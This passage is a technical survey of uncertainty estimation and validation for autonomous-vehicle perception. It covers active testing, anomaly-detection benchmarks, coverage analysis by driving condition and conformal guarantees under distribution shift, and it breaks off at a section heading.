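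In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 unlabelled frames, a detector is confident about 9,000 and wrong on 2% of them. It is uncertain about the other 1,000 and wrong on 30% of them. The true error rate is (180 + 300) / 10,000 = 4.8%, but the team doesn't know this and can label only 100 frames. It draws 50 from each group. A typical sample would contain one error among the confident frames and 15 among the uncertain ones, giving a raw error rate of 16%, more than three times the true rate.

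Confident frames make up 90% of the pool and 50% of the sample, so each gets a weight of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. Uncertain frames get 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The corrected estimate is

(1 × 1.8 + 15 × 0.2) / 100 = 4.8%

Kossen and colleagues use a slightly different weight, because a frame that already has a label can't be drawn again. For the m-th of M labels from a pool of N frames it is

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1 / ((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1)

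where q_m is the probability of drawing that frame at that step. In the example, the first weights are 1.79 and 0.21 instead of 1.8 and 0.2.

The correction removes the bias but does not guarantee a precise estimate. With 100 random frames, the estimate in the example would typically be off by 2.1 percentage points. An even split between the groups reduces this to 1.9. The best split, about 70 confident frames to 30 uncertain ones, reduces it to 1.8, which saves about a third of the labels. Choosing too many uncertain frames can be worse than drawing at random. With 95 uncertain frames and five confident ones, the typical error rises to 5.7 points, because each confident frame has a weight of 18, so a single mistake among the five moves the estimate by 18 points. If a team takes only the 100 frames with the highest uncertainty scores, the other frames have no chance of selection and no weight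 can correct for their absence.

In tests on small pictures of clothing, animals and vehicles, Kossen and colleagues predicted errors with a separate ensemble and needed between a quarter and half as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. When they instead used the entropy of the tested network, trained on only 250 images, the estimates were worse than with random sampling. The network was sometimes wrong with high confidence, and those images had a small probability of selection and a large weight in the estimate. Kossen and colleagues advise against relying on the tested model's own uncertainty and give every item a minimum probability of selection. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) notes that repeatedly retraining the separate model can be worthwhile when labels are the main cost. None of these tests used driving data.

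Good test frames are different from good training frames. In active testing, mutual information did worse than plain entropy because it leaves out errors that come from the input itself. For example, training on a frame with a half-hidden pedestrian may do little to improve the detector, but the frame should still count toward the error rate because the vehicle will meet such pedestrians on the road.

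### What vehicles upload

The NVIDIA system scores recordings that the cars have already collected. In a large fleet of customers' cars, selection has to start in the car, because the cars can't upload everything they record. A car that processes ten frames a second produces 288,000 frames in eight hours of driving. Its software therefore needs a trigger, a condition that makes it save a few seconds of sensor data to upload later. If only one frame in a thousand exceeded the uncertainty threshold, that would still leave 288 frames, many of them nearly identical, so the trigger also needs a pause after each upload.

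Running an ensemble in a car just to decide what to upload takes a lot of computation, so it is more attractive to use disagreement that is already available. In a 2021 talk at the computer vision conference CVPR, Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, described upload triggers of this kind, including mismatches between radar and camera and bounding boxes that jitter or flicker from frame to frame. If the detector finds a pedestrian in four frames, loses her in the fifth and finds her again in the sixth, the gap is probably an error, whatever the detector's confidence. A car can also run a new model in shadow mode, without control of the vehicle, and upload the scenes where the model's plan differs from what the driver did.

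Such triggers catch some errors that an uncertainty score would miss, but none of them fires when every sensor misses a pedestrian in every frame. They also bias everything built on the uploaded scenes, because a random sample of those scenes is not a random sample of driving. A developer can correct this by having each car upload a few frames regardless of any trigger. At one frame in 100,000, a thousand cars would send about 2,900 a day. Active testing would weight each of these as 100,000 frames of ordinary driving, so a handful of missed pedestrians among them would count for more than thousands of triggered scenes in the fleet's estimated error rate.

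## Tests of whether uncertainty reveals gaps in training coverage

Uncertainty estimates might show what a model failed to learn, which a fleet's error rate doesn't. To do so, they would have to indicate both whether a single input is unfamiliar, such as a mattress on a motorway, and whether the training data cover a whole driving condition, such as rainy nights, well enough. These are separate questions because the mattress can be unfamiliar even if the dataset contains thousands of hours of dry motorway, and a detector can do badly on rainy nights even if no single frame looks strange. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) similarly separates its tests into new objects, changed surroundings and both at once.

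### How a detector scores an unfamiliar object

An out-of-distribution detector computes an anomaly score for an input and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold. In road scenes it usually scores every pixel or lidar point. The simplest score, which Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, still use as a first step, is one minus the highest softmax probability:

s = 1 − max p_i

Softmax keeps only the differences between the logits. With two classes, logits of 12 and 10 give the same top probability, 0.88, as logits of 2 and 0, although the second pair gives both classes much weaker support. Two other scores keep that information. MaxLogit is the negative of the largest logit, here −12 and −2. The energy score is

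E = −log Σ_i exp(f_i)

and comes to −12.1 and −2.1. Higher values mean a more anomalous input, so both scores flag the second pixel first. RbA, short for "rejected by all", scores each class separately and flags pixels that get a low score for every class. Distances between features, like the density score of Beemelmanns and colleagues, serve the same purpose. Some methods also train on artificial anomalies, often objects cut out of everyday photographs and pasted into street scenes.

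### Why a network can be confident about something new

Training penalises a network only for confusing the classes in its training data. The network divides feature space among these classes, including regions without training examples, and its confidence grows with distance from the boundary between two classes. Suppose an unknown object produces logits of 2 and 0, which give a confidence of 0.88. Another unknown object with the same pattern of features at twice the strength might produce logits of 4 and 0, which give 0.98. The network is more confident about the second object even though that object is less like the training data.

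Unknown objects can also resemble known ones. The wire sides of a shopping trolley can look like a fence, and a dark plank lying flat can look like asphalt. An ensemble may not help, because all its members learned from the same images and could make the same mistake.

Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026), in *DriveOSS*, tested whether uncertainty reveals unknown objects in lidar recordings from clear, cloudy, rainy, snowy and night-time drives. They trained networks on 19 known classes and tested them on scenes that also contained objects such as ladders, shopping carts and garbage bags. With the softmax score, the AUROC for separating unknown from known points was 0.79 for one network and 0.26 for another, which means the second was usually more confident about unknown objects than about known ones. The RbA score raised the second network's AUROC to 0.90, so its outputs did contain the information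 needed to separate them. But on a third network, RbA reached only 0.45. A team that changes its network therefore has to test the anomaly score again.

### The road-scene benchmarks

*The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019) introduced the first public test of pixel-wise uncertainty on street scenes. Its Static part pastes objects into Cityscapes images, and its Lost & Found part uses photographs of real hazards on the road. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) has an anomaly track of real images from the web and a second track for road obstacles of known or unknown type.

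AUROC can be high on such data even when most flagged pixels are false alarms, because unknown objects fill little of the picture. Suppose 2,500 of a million pixels belong to unknown objects, and a threshold that catches 95% of them also flags 2% of the ordinary pixels. The detector then flags 2,375 pixels correctly and 19,950 wrongly, although its AUROC could be 0.99. *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (2021) therefore uses two other measures, as Fishyscapes does. Average precision (AP) is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, averaged over thresholds. FPR95 is the share of ordinary pixels that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the anomalous ones, which is 2% in the example.

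The table gives both measures in per cent. The softmax scores come from *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026), and the Lost & Found scores for OoDDINO come from *OoDDINO* (2025). The rest come from Mu and colleagues, who compiled them to compare with their own method.

| Method | SegmentMeIfYouCan anomaly track, AP / FPR95 | Fishyscapes Lost & Found, AP / FPR95 |
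|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax score | – | 1.3 / 44.8 |
| PEBAL (2022) | 49.1 / 40.8 | – |
| RbA (2023) | 90.9 / 11.6 | 70.8 / 6.3 |
| UNO (2024) | 96.3 / 2.0 | 74.8 / 2.7 |
| OoDDINO (2025) | 85.6 / 7.7 | 93.1 / 0.1 |
| PixOOD (journal version, 2026) | 68.9 / 54.3 | 93.6 / 0.5 |
| LARAD (2026) | 96.6 / 2.5 | 77.8 / 11.6 |

Scores have risen much since the early methods, but no method leads on both sets. Anomalies fill 13.8% of the pixels in the SegmentMeIfYouCan images and 0.23% in Lost & Found, so a random score would get an AP of about 14% on the first and 0.3% on the second. Mu and colleagues attribute their weaker result on Lost & Found to its very small, isolated obstacles, which methods based on scene layout tend to miss. The gap between UNO and LARAD on the anomaly track means little because the track's hidden test set has 100 images, according to *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly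 Segmentation* (2025). Pixel scores also favour large objects. *OoDIS* (2024) extends the labels so that a test can count individual objects instead of pixels.

Mu and colleagues argue that training on pasted objects teaches a network to detect foreign textures. Such a network may miss a traffic cone in the middle of a lane because the cone's texture is familiar. For their own training set, they cut objects out of Cityscapes scenes and placed them on the road, which gave over 6,000 images after manual filtering.

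### Newer tests on other roads and in bad weather

The high scores depend heavily on familiar surroundings. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar et al., 2025) presents a benchmark built from Indian roads in daylight and low light. On its still images, the best FPR95 was 3.0% with training data from the same roads. With training on Cityscapes, every method tested had an FPR95 between 51% and 97%, because the detectors flagged ordinary Indian streets as anomalies. When the test covered only the road surface, which looks similar in both datasets, PixOOD had an FPR95 of 5.1% after training on Cityscapes. On frames from a separate set of video clips, the best FPR95 was 24.7% even with Indian training data.

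Two of the methods trained on Cityscapes, RbA and UNO, found 80% of the anomalous pixels while flagging at most 15% of the ordinary ones. Detecting the remaining anomalies required a threshold so low that it also flagged much of the scene. These are the worst cases for a vehicle, because no practical threshold separates them from normal road.

Methods that use lidar also mistake many known objects for unknown ones. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) introduced a lidar and camera dataset for road anomalies, which Yan and colleagues describe as limited to clear daytime driving. In the broader conditions of DriveOSS, the best method reached an AUROC of 0.92, but when it caught 95% of the unknown points, it also flagged 33% of the known points as unknown. Yan and colleagues set a threshold on validation scenes and applied it to the test scenes. Accuracy on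 the known classes, measured as the mean overlap with the labels, fell from 41% to 23%, largely because the detector discarded cars, people and road as unknown.

Evidence on weather is mixed. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) reports that Mask2Anomaly, a leading method at the time, performed much worse in bad weather. On the synthetic scenes of *ClimaOoD* (2025), all four tested methods did worse in bad weather, but one method's AUROC fell only from 0.981 to 0.978 on city streets. The largest losses, three to five points of AP, came in tunnels and at night.

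### Uncertainty by driving condition

To look for thin coverage, engineers need to compare groups of frames. They tag each frame with attributes of the operational design domain, such as weather and light, and each object with its type, distance and occlusion. All items that share a tag or a combination of tags form a slice. Engineers then average the uncertainty over the n_a objects in slice a:

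U_a = (1/n_a) Σ u(x)

and set the result beside the slice's share of the training data and its error rate on a labelled sample. A count alone can mislead. DriveOSS has 184 night-time frames in its training split, but they all come from one drive, and at ten frames a second they cover about 18 seconds. Yan and colleagues added two other datasets for training, but by their own listing these contain clear weather and rain, with no night driving.

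Suppose a team runs an ensemble on its pedestrian recordings and gets the following invented figures:

| Condition | Training frames | Total uncertainty (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Missed pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 70,000 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 4% |
| Rain, day | 8,000 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 5% |
| Dry, night | 20,000 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 12% |
| Rain, night | 2,000 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 24% |

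If half of the pedestrians in the rain recordings but only a fifth of those in the dry ones appear at night, the detector misses 14.5% of pedestrians in rain and 5.6% in dry weather. A team that saw only these averages might send its test cars out on wet afternoons, even though rain raises the miss rate by day only from 4% to 5%. Most of the increase comes from rain and darkness together. Testing every combination of conditions is hard, though, because five kinds of weather, three light levels, four distance bands and six object types make 360 combinations, many of which will have almost no data.

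A Bayesian network is one way to organise such a search. It is a graph that links conditions to the errors they may cause, with a table of probabilities at each node. Adee and colleagues at Bosch proposed using one in 2021 to find triggering conditions in the sense of ISO 21448, with expert knowledge for the links and data for the probabilities. In the example, the graph would link rain and darkness to a missed pedestrian:

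P(miss, rain, night) = P(rain) · P(night | rain) · P(miss | rain, night)

Engineers can also start from an error and calculate how likely it is to have occurred under each condition. If 10% of all pedestrians appear in rain, rainy nights account for 5% of pedestrians but 18% of misses. Dry days account for 44% of misses because they are so common. The slice with the highest error rate may therefore not contain the most errors, so a team needs both the error rate and the share of errors to decide where to work first.

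The graph accounts only for the conditions it lists. If the miss rate on some rainy nights is far above the rate predicted from the tables, the cause may be a missing condition, such as dirt on the lens. But engineers have to notice the discrepancy and identify the cause themselves.

### Missing data or noise

The high mutual information on rainy nights suggests that training data is missing for those conditions. The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is too unreliable to confirm this, so the team should check the training data before paying for new recordings.

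A simple check is to show people the camera images without lidar data or neighbouring frames. If they can find the pedestrians that the detector missed, the images contain enough information and the model failed to use it. If they can't, training on more images of the same kind won't help much.

A second check uses only data that the team already has. The team trains the detector on 125, 500 and 2,000 rainy-night frames, keeps everything else the same, and tests each version on a separate set of rainy nights. Suppose the detectors miss 48%, 32% and 24% of the pedestrians. The first fourfold increase in frames lowers the miss rate by 16 percentage points and the second by 8. If the gain keeps halving, 8,000 frames would lower the miss rate to 20% and 32,000 to 18%, but no amount would lower it below about 16%. More data could then remove about 8 of the remaining 24 points. The other 16 require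 a different remedy, such as a radar, a lower speed, or an operational design domain that excludes heavy rain at night. An extrapolation from three measurements is rough, so the team should buy the frames in batches, perhaps chosen by active learning, and update the curve after each batch.

Comparing similar situations can rule out other causes of uncertainty. In *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023) studied an ensemble of agents moving through a simulated grid. The agents disagreed in situations missing from their training, but also in familiar ones where several moves were equally good. To separate the two, Eilers and colleagues subtracted the disagreement in the nearest familiar situation. A team could likewise measure the uncertainty for a pedestrian half hidden by a van on a rainy night,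 then subtract the uncertainty for a similar pedestrian on a dry night. This would remove the effect of the van. The difference would still combine a lack of rainy data with noise from the rain itself, so the comparison can't replace the training runs.

### Statistical distance between datasets

Slices require tags, whereas a statistical distance compares two sets of data without them. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)* (2024) describes SafeML, a method from the German research institute and its partners. During development, engineers record how features are distributed in the training data. In operation, software computes the same distribution over a batch of new inputs and measures the distance between the two. One option is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions:

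D = max_x |F_train(x) − F_op(x)|

If 10% of training frames but 60% of new frames fall below a certain brightness, D is at least 0.5. The Wasserstein distance adds up the gap between the two shares over all brightness values, so it also reflects how much darker the new frames are.

Part 2 (2024) converts the distance into an expected error. Fraunhofer IESE took half of the images in a German traffic-sign dataset, corrupted overlapping parts of them with effects such as blur and fog, and formed 1,500 batches of 50 images. It then fitted a curve that predicts a classifier's error rate in a batch from the batch's distance to the training data. The resulting uncertainty was between 0 and 0.11 for ten batches of ordinary traffic signs and between 0.88 and 1.00 for ten batches of house numbers. In a second test, which used a person detector trained on a set of everyday photographs called COCO,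 the uncertainty was 0.01 to 0.15 on COCO and 0.43 to 0.47 on Cityscapes.

House numbers are an easy test, because any answer from a traffic-sign classifier would be wrong. Cityscapes is closer to what a real vehicle would encounter, but Fraunhofer IESE doesn't compare the values of about 0.44 with the person detector's actual errors on that dataset. The test therefore shows that the method can tell the datasets apart, but not how well it predicts those errors.

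In *Validating Machine Learning-based Highly Automated Driving Functions by Diversity*, De Candido (2023) trained a classifier to guess which of two public sets of motorway recordings, highD or NGSIM, a recording came from. It was right more than 90% of the time. On two samples from the same set, it was right about half the time, as expected from guessing. The shift between highD and NGSIM reduced the accuracy of lane-change prediction by up to 70%.

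Such distances describe a whole batch, so they can fail to reveal a rare condition. If 10% of the frames in a batch are unfamiliar and the rest match the training data, the unfamiliar frames can raise the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance by at most 0.1. With 50 frames, chance alone produces a distance above 0.19 about one time in twenty. A larger batch reduces the noise but takes longer to collect. If the distance rises, engineers still have to find out whether rain, a new camera or a different city caused it.

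### RISC and a limited testing budget

If a team can inspect only a few hundred frames, it may want to start with the most dangerous conditions. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, proposes a procedure called Risk-Informed Slice Coverage for this. Engineers list risky slices, with suggestions from a language model if they wish, and weight each one by severity, exposure, difficulty of detection and the danger that good average results create false trust. Software tags the frames with cheap signals such as brightness and box height, and ranks them by

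r(x) = Σ_i w_i z_i(x) + λ u(x)

where z_i is 1 if the frame belongs to slice i and 0 otherwise, w_i is the weight of the slice, and u is an optional uncertainty term. The frames with the highest scores go to the inspectors, and the report has to state which slices remain poorly covered.

Hüger tried this with a small pedestrian detector, YOLOv8n, on 1,000 front-camera frames, with a selection budget of 200 frames. Of the selected frames, 98.5% belonged to a risky slice and contained at least one missed pedestrian, compared with 34.0% for random selection and 35.0% for a simple set of rules.

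The comparison makes the ranking look better than it is. The measure counts only frames in a risky slice, and 634 of the 1,000 frames were outside every slice, so random selection could score only about 37% on average. Random selection scored 34.0%, so more than nine in ten of the slice frames it drew probably contained a miss. Any 200 frames from the slices would then have scored above 90%, with or without weights. Misses were also hard to avoid, because the detector overlooked 95.5% of the labelled pedestrians in the random sample.

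The experiment also provides little evidence about uncertainty, because the uncertainty term appears to have contributed nothing to the scores. Hüger's published example scores equal the sums of the slice weights. For instance, a frame with small pedestrians (0.15), a crowd (0.08) and possible occlusion by a vehicle (0.23) scores 0.46.

The coverage statement is the more useful part of the procedure. The pool contained only two night frames and three with glare. The procedure selected both night frames but none of the glare frames. A frame with glare alone scored 0.11, and 249 frames, more than enough to fill the budget, had a small-pedestrian tag worth 0.15. Without the statement, a reader could take the 98.5% figure as evidence about night and glare too. Hüger suggests adding quotas for each slice and random controls in future work.

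### Gaps that nobody listed

RISC, the Bayesian network and the averages by condition all start from a list of attributes. Hüger's language model generated a slice for pedestrians at crosswalks, but he dropped it because no easily obtained signal identified such frames reliably. Three of the slices he kept depend on boxes from the detector he was testing. If the detector misses everyone in a frame, the frame gets no tag for small pedestrians, crowds or occlusion.

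Uncertainty can reveal an unlisted gap only if the model is uncertain about inputs in that gap. A detector trained on images with unlabeled kick-scooter riders may confidently treat them as background. If these riders are not analyzed as a separate group and are spread evenly over wet and dry days, average uncertainty will not stand out in any condition. The distance between training and operating data will also be small, because the training images contain such riders too.

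Labelling random frames, including those where the model is confident, can reveal such gaps even if no one has identified them beforehand, provided the labellers receive better instructions than the original labellers had. Rarer gaps require labelling more frames. A situation that occurs in one frame in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of 1,000.

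## Statistical guarantees and their transfer to new driving conditions

A random sample of 1,000 frames can support a firm statement about how often a detector errs on frames like those in the sample, although it will probably contain none of the rarest situations. Conformal prediction and several related methods use labelled data to set a safety margin or a rejection threshold with a proven limit on the error rate. The proofs hold for any network, however poor its uncertainty estimates, but they assume that the data the vehicle encounters will be distributed like the sample. That assumption fails when a car drives from a dry street into heavy rain.

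### From 99 errors to a safety margin

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. It needs a trained model and some labelled calibration data that played no part in the training. Suppose an engineer wants to enlarge pedestrian boxes so that at least 90% of them contain the whole labelled box, which allows a miss rate α of 10%:

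1. The engineer collects 99 labelled pedestrians that the detector found.
2. For each one, the engineer measures how far the labelled box sticks out beyond the detector's box on the worst of its four sides.
3. The engineer sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest and picks number k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90.
4. If the 90th smallest error is 12 pixels, the vehicle's software extends every new box by 12 pixels on each side.

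The proof uses only the ranks of the errors. If the next pedestrian comes from the same source as the other 99, her error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the joint ranking. The margin is large enough if her error is among the 90 smallest, which has a probability of 90%. Data are exchangeable when every order of the observations is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, but 99 pedestrians on dry streets followed by one in the rain do not.

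The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. For a particular set of 99 errors, the true coverage will usually be between 83% and 95%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 calibration points, which narrows the range to about 88% to 92%.

The 90% coverage is also an average over conditions. If nine in ten pedestrians appear in dry weather, a margin that covers all of them but none of the pedestrians in rain still has 90% coverage. As with temperature scaling, engineers can calibrate separately for rain if they have enough labelled recordings of it.

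A fixed margin of 12 pixels hardly matters for a pedestrian close to the car, but it more than doubles the width of the box around a distant one who is 20 pixels wide. To adapt the margin to each box, engineers can divide each error by the detector's uncertainty estimate σ before sorting. If the 90th smallest ratio is 2, each box gets a margin of 2σ, which is 6 pixels when σ is 3 pixels and 20 pixels when σ is 10. The coverage holds even if σ is random noise, but the margins are wide in the right places only if σ is larger where the detector's errors tend to be larger.

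In *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*, Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024) address two problems in street scenes. First, four separate margins with a 10% miss rate each guarantee only 60% coverage for the whole box, so their method applies a correction that accounts for the correlation between the edges. Second, the method chooses margins by class, and these would be the wrong margins if the detector mistook a pedestrian for a rider. It therefore first computes a set of classes that contains the right one with 99% probability and chooses the margins from that set, which gives a nominal joint coverage of 0.99 × 0.9 = 89.1%. The guarantee covers only objects that the detector found. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) uses a simpler method for the edges and reports that one uniform margin on all sides was more efficient in its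 tests.

### A limit on missed objects

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the idea from a yes-or-no error to a graded loss, such as the share of a frame's labelled objects that the detector misses. Engineers choose the highest confidence threshold for which

n/(n + 1) · R̂ + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

where R̂ is the average loss over n calibration frames and B is the largest possible loss. With 99 frames, a largest loss of 1 and a limit of 20%, the measured average may be at most 19.2%. The expected share of missed objects in a new frame is then at most 20%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that split conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise.

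*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) lists three conditions on the loss. It must be bounded, a more cautious setting must never increase it, and the most cautious setting must meet the limit. The miss rate satisfies the second condition, since lowering the confidence threshold only adds boxes. It can fail the third. If the detector outputs no box for a quarter of the pedestrians, even at the lowest threshold, the miss rate can't be reduced to 20%.

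The share of wrong boxes among the accepted ones is harder to control because it can rise as the threshold rises. Suppose a frame contains a wrong box with a score of 0.9 and a correct one with a score of 0.8. At a threshold of 0.7, both are accepted and half of the accepted boxes are wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.85 removes the correct box, so the only accepted box is wrong. The original conformal risk control procedure can exceed its limit by a wide margin with such losses. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extend the theory to cover them.

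### Learn then Test

In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) had already shown how to control such losses by testing, for each candidate threshold, the null hypothesis that its true error rate exceeds the limit α. Engineers compute a p-value from the calibration data, and the threshold passes if the p-value is at most δ, for example 5%. With 1,000 frames and a limit of 10%, a threshold with a measured error rate of 7% passes, with a p-value of about 0.002. A threshold with a measured rate of 9% fails, with a p-value of 0.43, because chance could easily produce that result even if the true rate were slightly above 10%.

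Testing 100 thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by chance. Engineers could require a p-value below 0.0005 for each, but this makes it hard for any threshold to pass. *Learn then Test* also allows them to test thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the strictest and moving towards more permissive ones until one fails. They then use the last threshold that passed. With this method, each test can use the full 5% significance level.

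The guarantee is P(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ, where λ̂ is the selected threshold, R(λ̂) is its true error rate and α is the limit on that rate. With δ = 0.05, a team that calibrates once can be 95% confident that its threshold meets the limit. Conformal risk control limits only the average error rate over possible calibration sets, so the error rate resulting from any one set may exceed α. For a vehicle that will go into production with one threshold, the stronger guarantee is usually worth the additional data it requires.

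### Uncertainty wrappers

Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE developed uncertainty wrappers, which bound the error rate separately for each situation. In *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022), Groß, Adler and colleagues define certainty as a lower bound, justified at a stated confidence level, on the probability that an output is correct. Uncertainty is one minus that bound.

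A wrapper estimates a network's uncertainty without changing the network. A decision tree sorts inputs by factors that affect their quality, such as rain, darkness or blur, until each leaf contains inputs with similar error rates. Engineers then count the errors in each leaf on separate calibration data and calculate an upper bound on the leaf's error rate. According to *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022), a second model checks whether the input lies within the intended scope of use, and the wrapper combines the estimates from both models.

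*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) applies the method to traffic signs, with a tree of at most eight levels, at least 200 calibration samples per leaf, and a confidence level of 99.9%. Under an exact binomial bound, a leaf with 10 errors in 200 samples would get an uncertainty of about 12% rather than the observed 5%, and a leaf with no errors in 200 samples would get 3.4%. An engineer can read the tree and see why the estimate rose, which is difficult with an ensemble. But every input in a leaf gets the same value, so the estimate can jump when slightly heavier rain moves an input to another leaf.

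| Method | Guarantee | Conditions besides similar data in use |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | The margin contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α, averaged over calibration sets | Exchangeable calibration data unseen in training |
| Conformal risk control | The expected loss is at most α, averaged over calibration sets | A bounded loss that never rises with caution and can meet the limit |
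| Learn then Test | The selected threshold's true error rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ | Independent calibration units and a testing procedure fixed in advance |
| Uncertainty wrapper | The error rate in a leaf is below its bound at the stated confidence | Representative calibration data not used to build the tree |

### When the vehicle leaves the calibration data

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026), which reports work still in progress, applies conformal risk control to a camera detector, YOLOv8x, with a limit of 20% on missed objects. On DAWN, a set of real traffic images in bad weather, a single threshold for all conditions exceeded this limit in fog, where the detector missed 25.1% of objects. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand kept the miss rate between 18.8% and 19.4%, but produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

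A threshold calibrated on clear days in BDD100K, a set of American driving recordings, missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Thresholds calibrated for night brought the miss rate back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, more than any planner could brake for. Calibration can only reduce one type of error by increasing the other, and at night none of these thresholds kept both acceptably low for this detector.

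Taylor and colleagues propose letting the engineer choose λ, the number of false alarms that are as bad as one missed object. If a box contains a real object with probability p, dropping it has an expected loss of λp, and keeping it has an expected loss of 1 − p. The vehicle should keep the box if p ≥ 1/(1 + λ), so with λ = 9 it keeps every box with a probability of at least 10%. This rule won't guarantee a miss rate until they add conformal risk control, which they plan to do.

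It is hard to guess from the description of a shift how much it will change prediction errors. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tests a method that predicts positions six seconds ahead by assuming constant speed and direction. Moving from Boston to Singapore hardly changed the errors, whose 90th percentile was 23.9 m in one city and 23.7 m in the other. But a margin calibrated on vehicles driving straight covered only 66.9% of turning vehicles instead of 90%. Even a valid guarantee can be useless for planning, because a 24 m margin is far too wide to show which lane a car will be in.

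Shift can also make prediction regions too wide. In *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), regions calibrated on slow road users covered 99.8% of fast ones against a target of 90%. The paper presents this as robustness, but the method does not ensure that shift raises coverage rather than lowering it. In the paper's other test, coverage stayed near 90% in new scenes because half of each new scene was used for calibration. In *Beyond Confidence* (2025), simulated motion blur reduced coverage on a set of small everyday pictures from 92.3% to 77.2%, while coverage on another image set stayed at about 90% in simulated fog.

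### Remedies and what they require

Calibrating separately for each condition works if the vehicle can recognise the condition. The vehicle can easily get distance from the bounding box, but weather is harder to recognise, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not isolate fog.

If only the mix of conditions changes, engineers can reweight the calibration frames as in active testing, with the weight

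w(x) = p_use(x) / p_cal(x)

which is how much more common such frames are in use than in the calibration set. Suppose 100 of 1,000 calibration frames show rain, but the car will spend half its time in the rain. Rainy frames get a weight of 5 and dry ones 0.56. The uneven weights reduce the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², from 1,000 to 360. The method also requires that a frame with a given appearance leads to the same errors in both places, and it cannot help if the calibration set contains no rain at all.

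For gradual changes, Angelopoulos and Bates describe giving recent data more weight. The possible loss of coverage is then at most 2 Σ w̃_i ε_i, where w̃_i is the normalised weight of observation i and ε_i measures how far its distribution lies from the current one. The ε_i are unknown in practice, so the bound helps explain why the method works but can't be calculated. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) applies similar weights to graded losses. These methods also need correct labels for the recent data. For trajectory prediction, the labels are available a few seconds later, once the other car's path has been observed, but nobody labels a detector's frames while the car is driving through rain.

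*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) instead uses unlabelled data from the new condition, which a test fleet can collect cheaply. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) assumes that the calibration data contain every subpopulation but that the proportions in use are unknown. Calibrating for the worst subpopulation maintained coverage for every mix tested, but the prediction sets were much larger than necessary. A driver-assistance function calibrated this way would apply the cautious margins needed for night rain even in sunny daytime conditions.

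### A test for thresholds in a new condition

All these remedies depend on assumptions that may fail, so a safety engineer may prefer to check directly whether an old threshold still works. The October preprint *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) proposes such a test and applies it to lidar detection of cars.

Two ensembles of four PointPillars networks were trained, one on KITTI and one on nuScenes. A detection counts only if at least three of the four networks make it, and it then receives two uncertainty scores. The spatial score is one minus the average overlap between pairs of the networks' boxes, so pairwise overlaps of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.7 give 0.25. The existence score is one minus the average confidence of all four networks, with 0 for a network that did not make the detection, so confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0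 give 0.4.

The vehicle rejects every detection whose score exceeds a threshold. The performance target limits the average per-frame share of accepted detections that are wrong. A detection is wrong if it overlaps no annotated car by at least 0.5. Patel and Jung fixed target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% before computing any outcome, and added exploratory limits of 5% and 10% to see where the test would give a clear result.

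They select a threshold in one condition with Learn then Test, at an error probability of 5%, and use it unchanged in another. On separate data from the new condition, they compute a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong detections. With a limit of 10%, there are three possible outcomes:

- An interval from 5% to 9% lies entirely below the limit, so the target is applicable in the new condition.
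- An interval from 12% to 19% lies entirely above it, so the target is not applicable.
- An interval from 8% to 13% contains the limit, so the outcome is not determined.

Patel and Jung transferred the thresholds in both directions between near and far objects on each dataset, between clear weather and rain on nuScenes, and between the two datasets. They separated near from far objects at the median detection distance, about 35 m on KITTI and 21 m on nuScenes. A change of dataset also changes the sensor, the country and the trained detector, so they treat it as a control rather than a triggering condition.

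### What happened to the thresholds

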